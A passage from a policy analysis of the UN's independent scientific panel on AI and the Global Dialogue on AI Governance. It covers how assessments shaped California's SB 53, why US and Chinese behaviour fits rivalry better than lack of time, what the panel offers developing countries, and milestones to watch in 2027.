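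Some assessments influence governments faster. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. They published their final report in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 about three months later. Participants at the July meeting noted that the law's reporting rules draw on that report and on the International AI Safety Report. The experts had released a draft in March, and legislators already had a bill they could amend. The governor had also asked for the advice, whereas no government is known to have promised to act in response to the Panel.

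There is hardly any public record of preparatory steps, such as a minister asking officials for a written response, a parliamentary committee opening an inquiry, or a negotiator dropping an old position. The main powers said much the same in September as they had in June. If time were the only obstacle, some of these steps should be visible by now.

The other explanation is that governments with leading AI companies respond to incidents and to each other. This fits the United States well, since it suspended two models and signed an accord with six companies while rejecting the UN's role. A better report in 2027 is unlikely to change that, because the United States objects to international authority over AI, whatever the quality of the evidence. Participants in the July discussion thought the General Assembly would achieve little of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on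 specific issues.

China is a less clear case. The same participants say the risk categories used in the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. If so, the reports have influenced how a leading AI power describes the problem, although its government never publicly promised to follow them. Such influence takes years, and governments rarely cite its source, so the Panel could have a similar effect without anyone noticing for some time.

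Rivalry therefore explains American behaviour better than lack of time does, but for most of the other 191 member states it is too early to say.

### Countries without their own experts

The Panel has more to offer governments that cannot assess AI themselves. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, says in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that most developing countries lack the capabilities to build, govern and benefit from AI. They risk depending on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data. The United States can test a model before its release and the EU can demand documents from its developer, but a small health ministry may have only the seller's marketing material.

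Such a ministry can use the Panel's work without a treaty. It could ask whether local clinics can follow up the patients an AI tool identifies, or have native speakers test a chatbot before schools adopt it. Both ideas come from the Panel's publications, and either could change what the ministry buys within months. Without the Panel, officials could find much of the same research elsewhere, but they would have to choose among companies, foreign governments and think tanks as sources, each with its own interests.

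One reason to expect less is that trust in an assessment depends largely on how scientists and officials work together, as Clark and colleagues found, and most Panel members have had little time for that. Another is that poorer countries cannot make a foreign developer change how it trains its models. According to a study launched during the Dialogue and described in the FES account, countries that buy AI can still put pressure on its makers through procurement, energy, labour and access to their markets. A large group of buyers might manage this if they agreed on their demands, and the Panel could supply evidence for those demands.

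### What to watch in 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs must broker "common understandings" that will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

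The Panel will find it hard to help because its first comprehensive report is due in May, and governments will have to start discussing common understandings well before then. Unless the Panel shares its main findings early, negotiators will rely on a preliminary report whose data end in May 2026 and any briefs published by then. Tanner and colleagues listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as subjects for forthcoming briefs, but neither of the two briefs published in 2026 was about any of these. The brief on governance instruments would be especially useful, since the Panel admitted in July that it had little evidence about which rules work.

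The wording of the common understandings will be a better test of the Panel's influence than the number of times they mention it. A sentence on the need for capacity-building would show little, because governments wanted that already. It would mean more if governments agreed on a definition of an AI incident, the Group of 77 adopted the Panel's warnings about autonomous systems, or a government accepted a finding it had earlier resisted. The Panel's influence would also be much easier to trace if governments promised to reply in writing to its next report.

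In September governments must consider whether to keep the two bodies going. The Panel's members have three-year terms, but as participants at the July meeting pointed out, the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session. In more than 500 of the submissions made before the Geneva meeting, contributors asked for the process to continue. Guterres, who has promoted the Panel since before it existed, leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to argue for it. If governments kept the Panel but let the Dialogue lapse, the Panel's scientists would still write a report every year but would lose the meeting where they present it.
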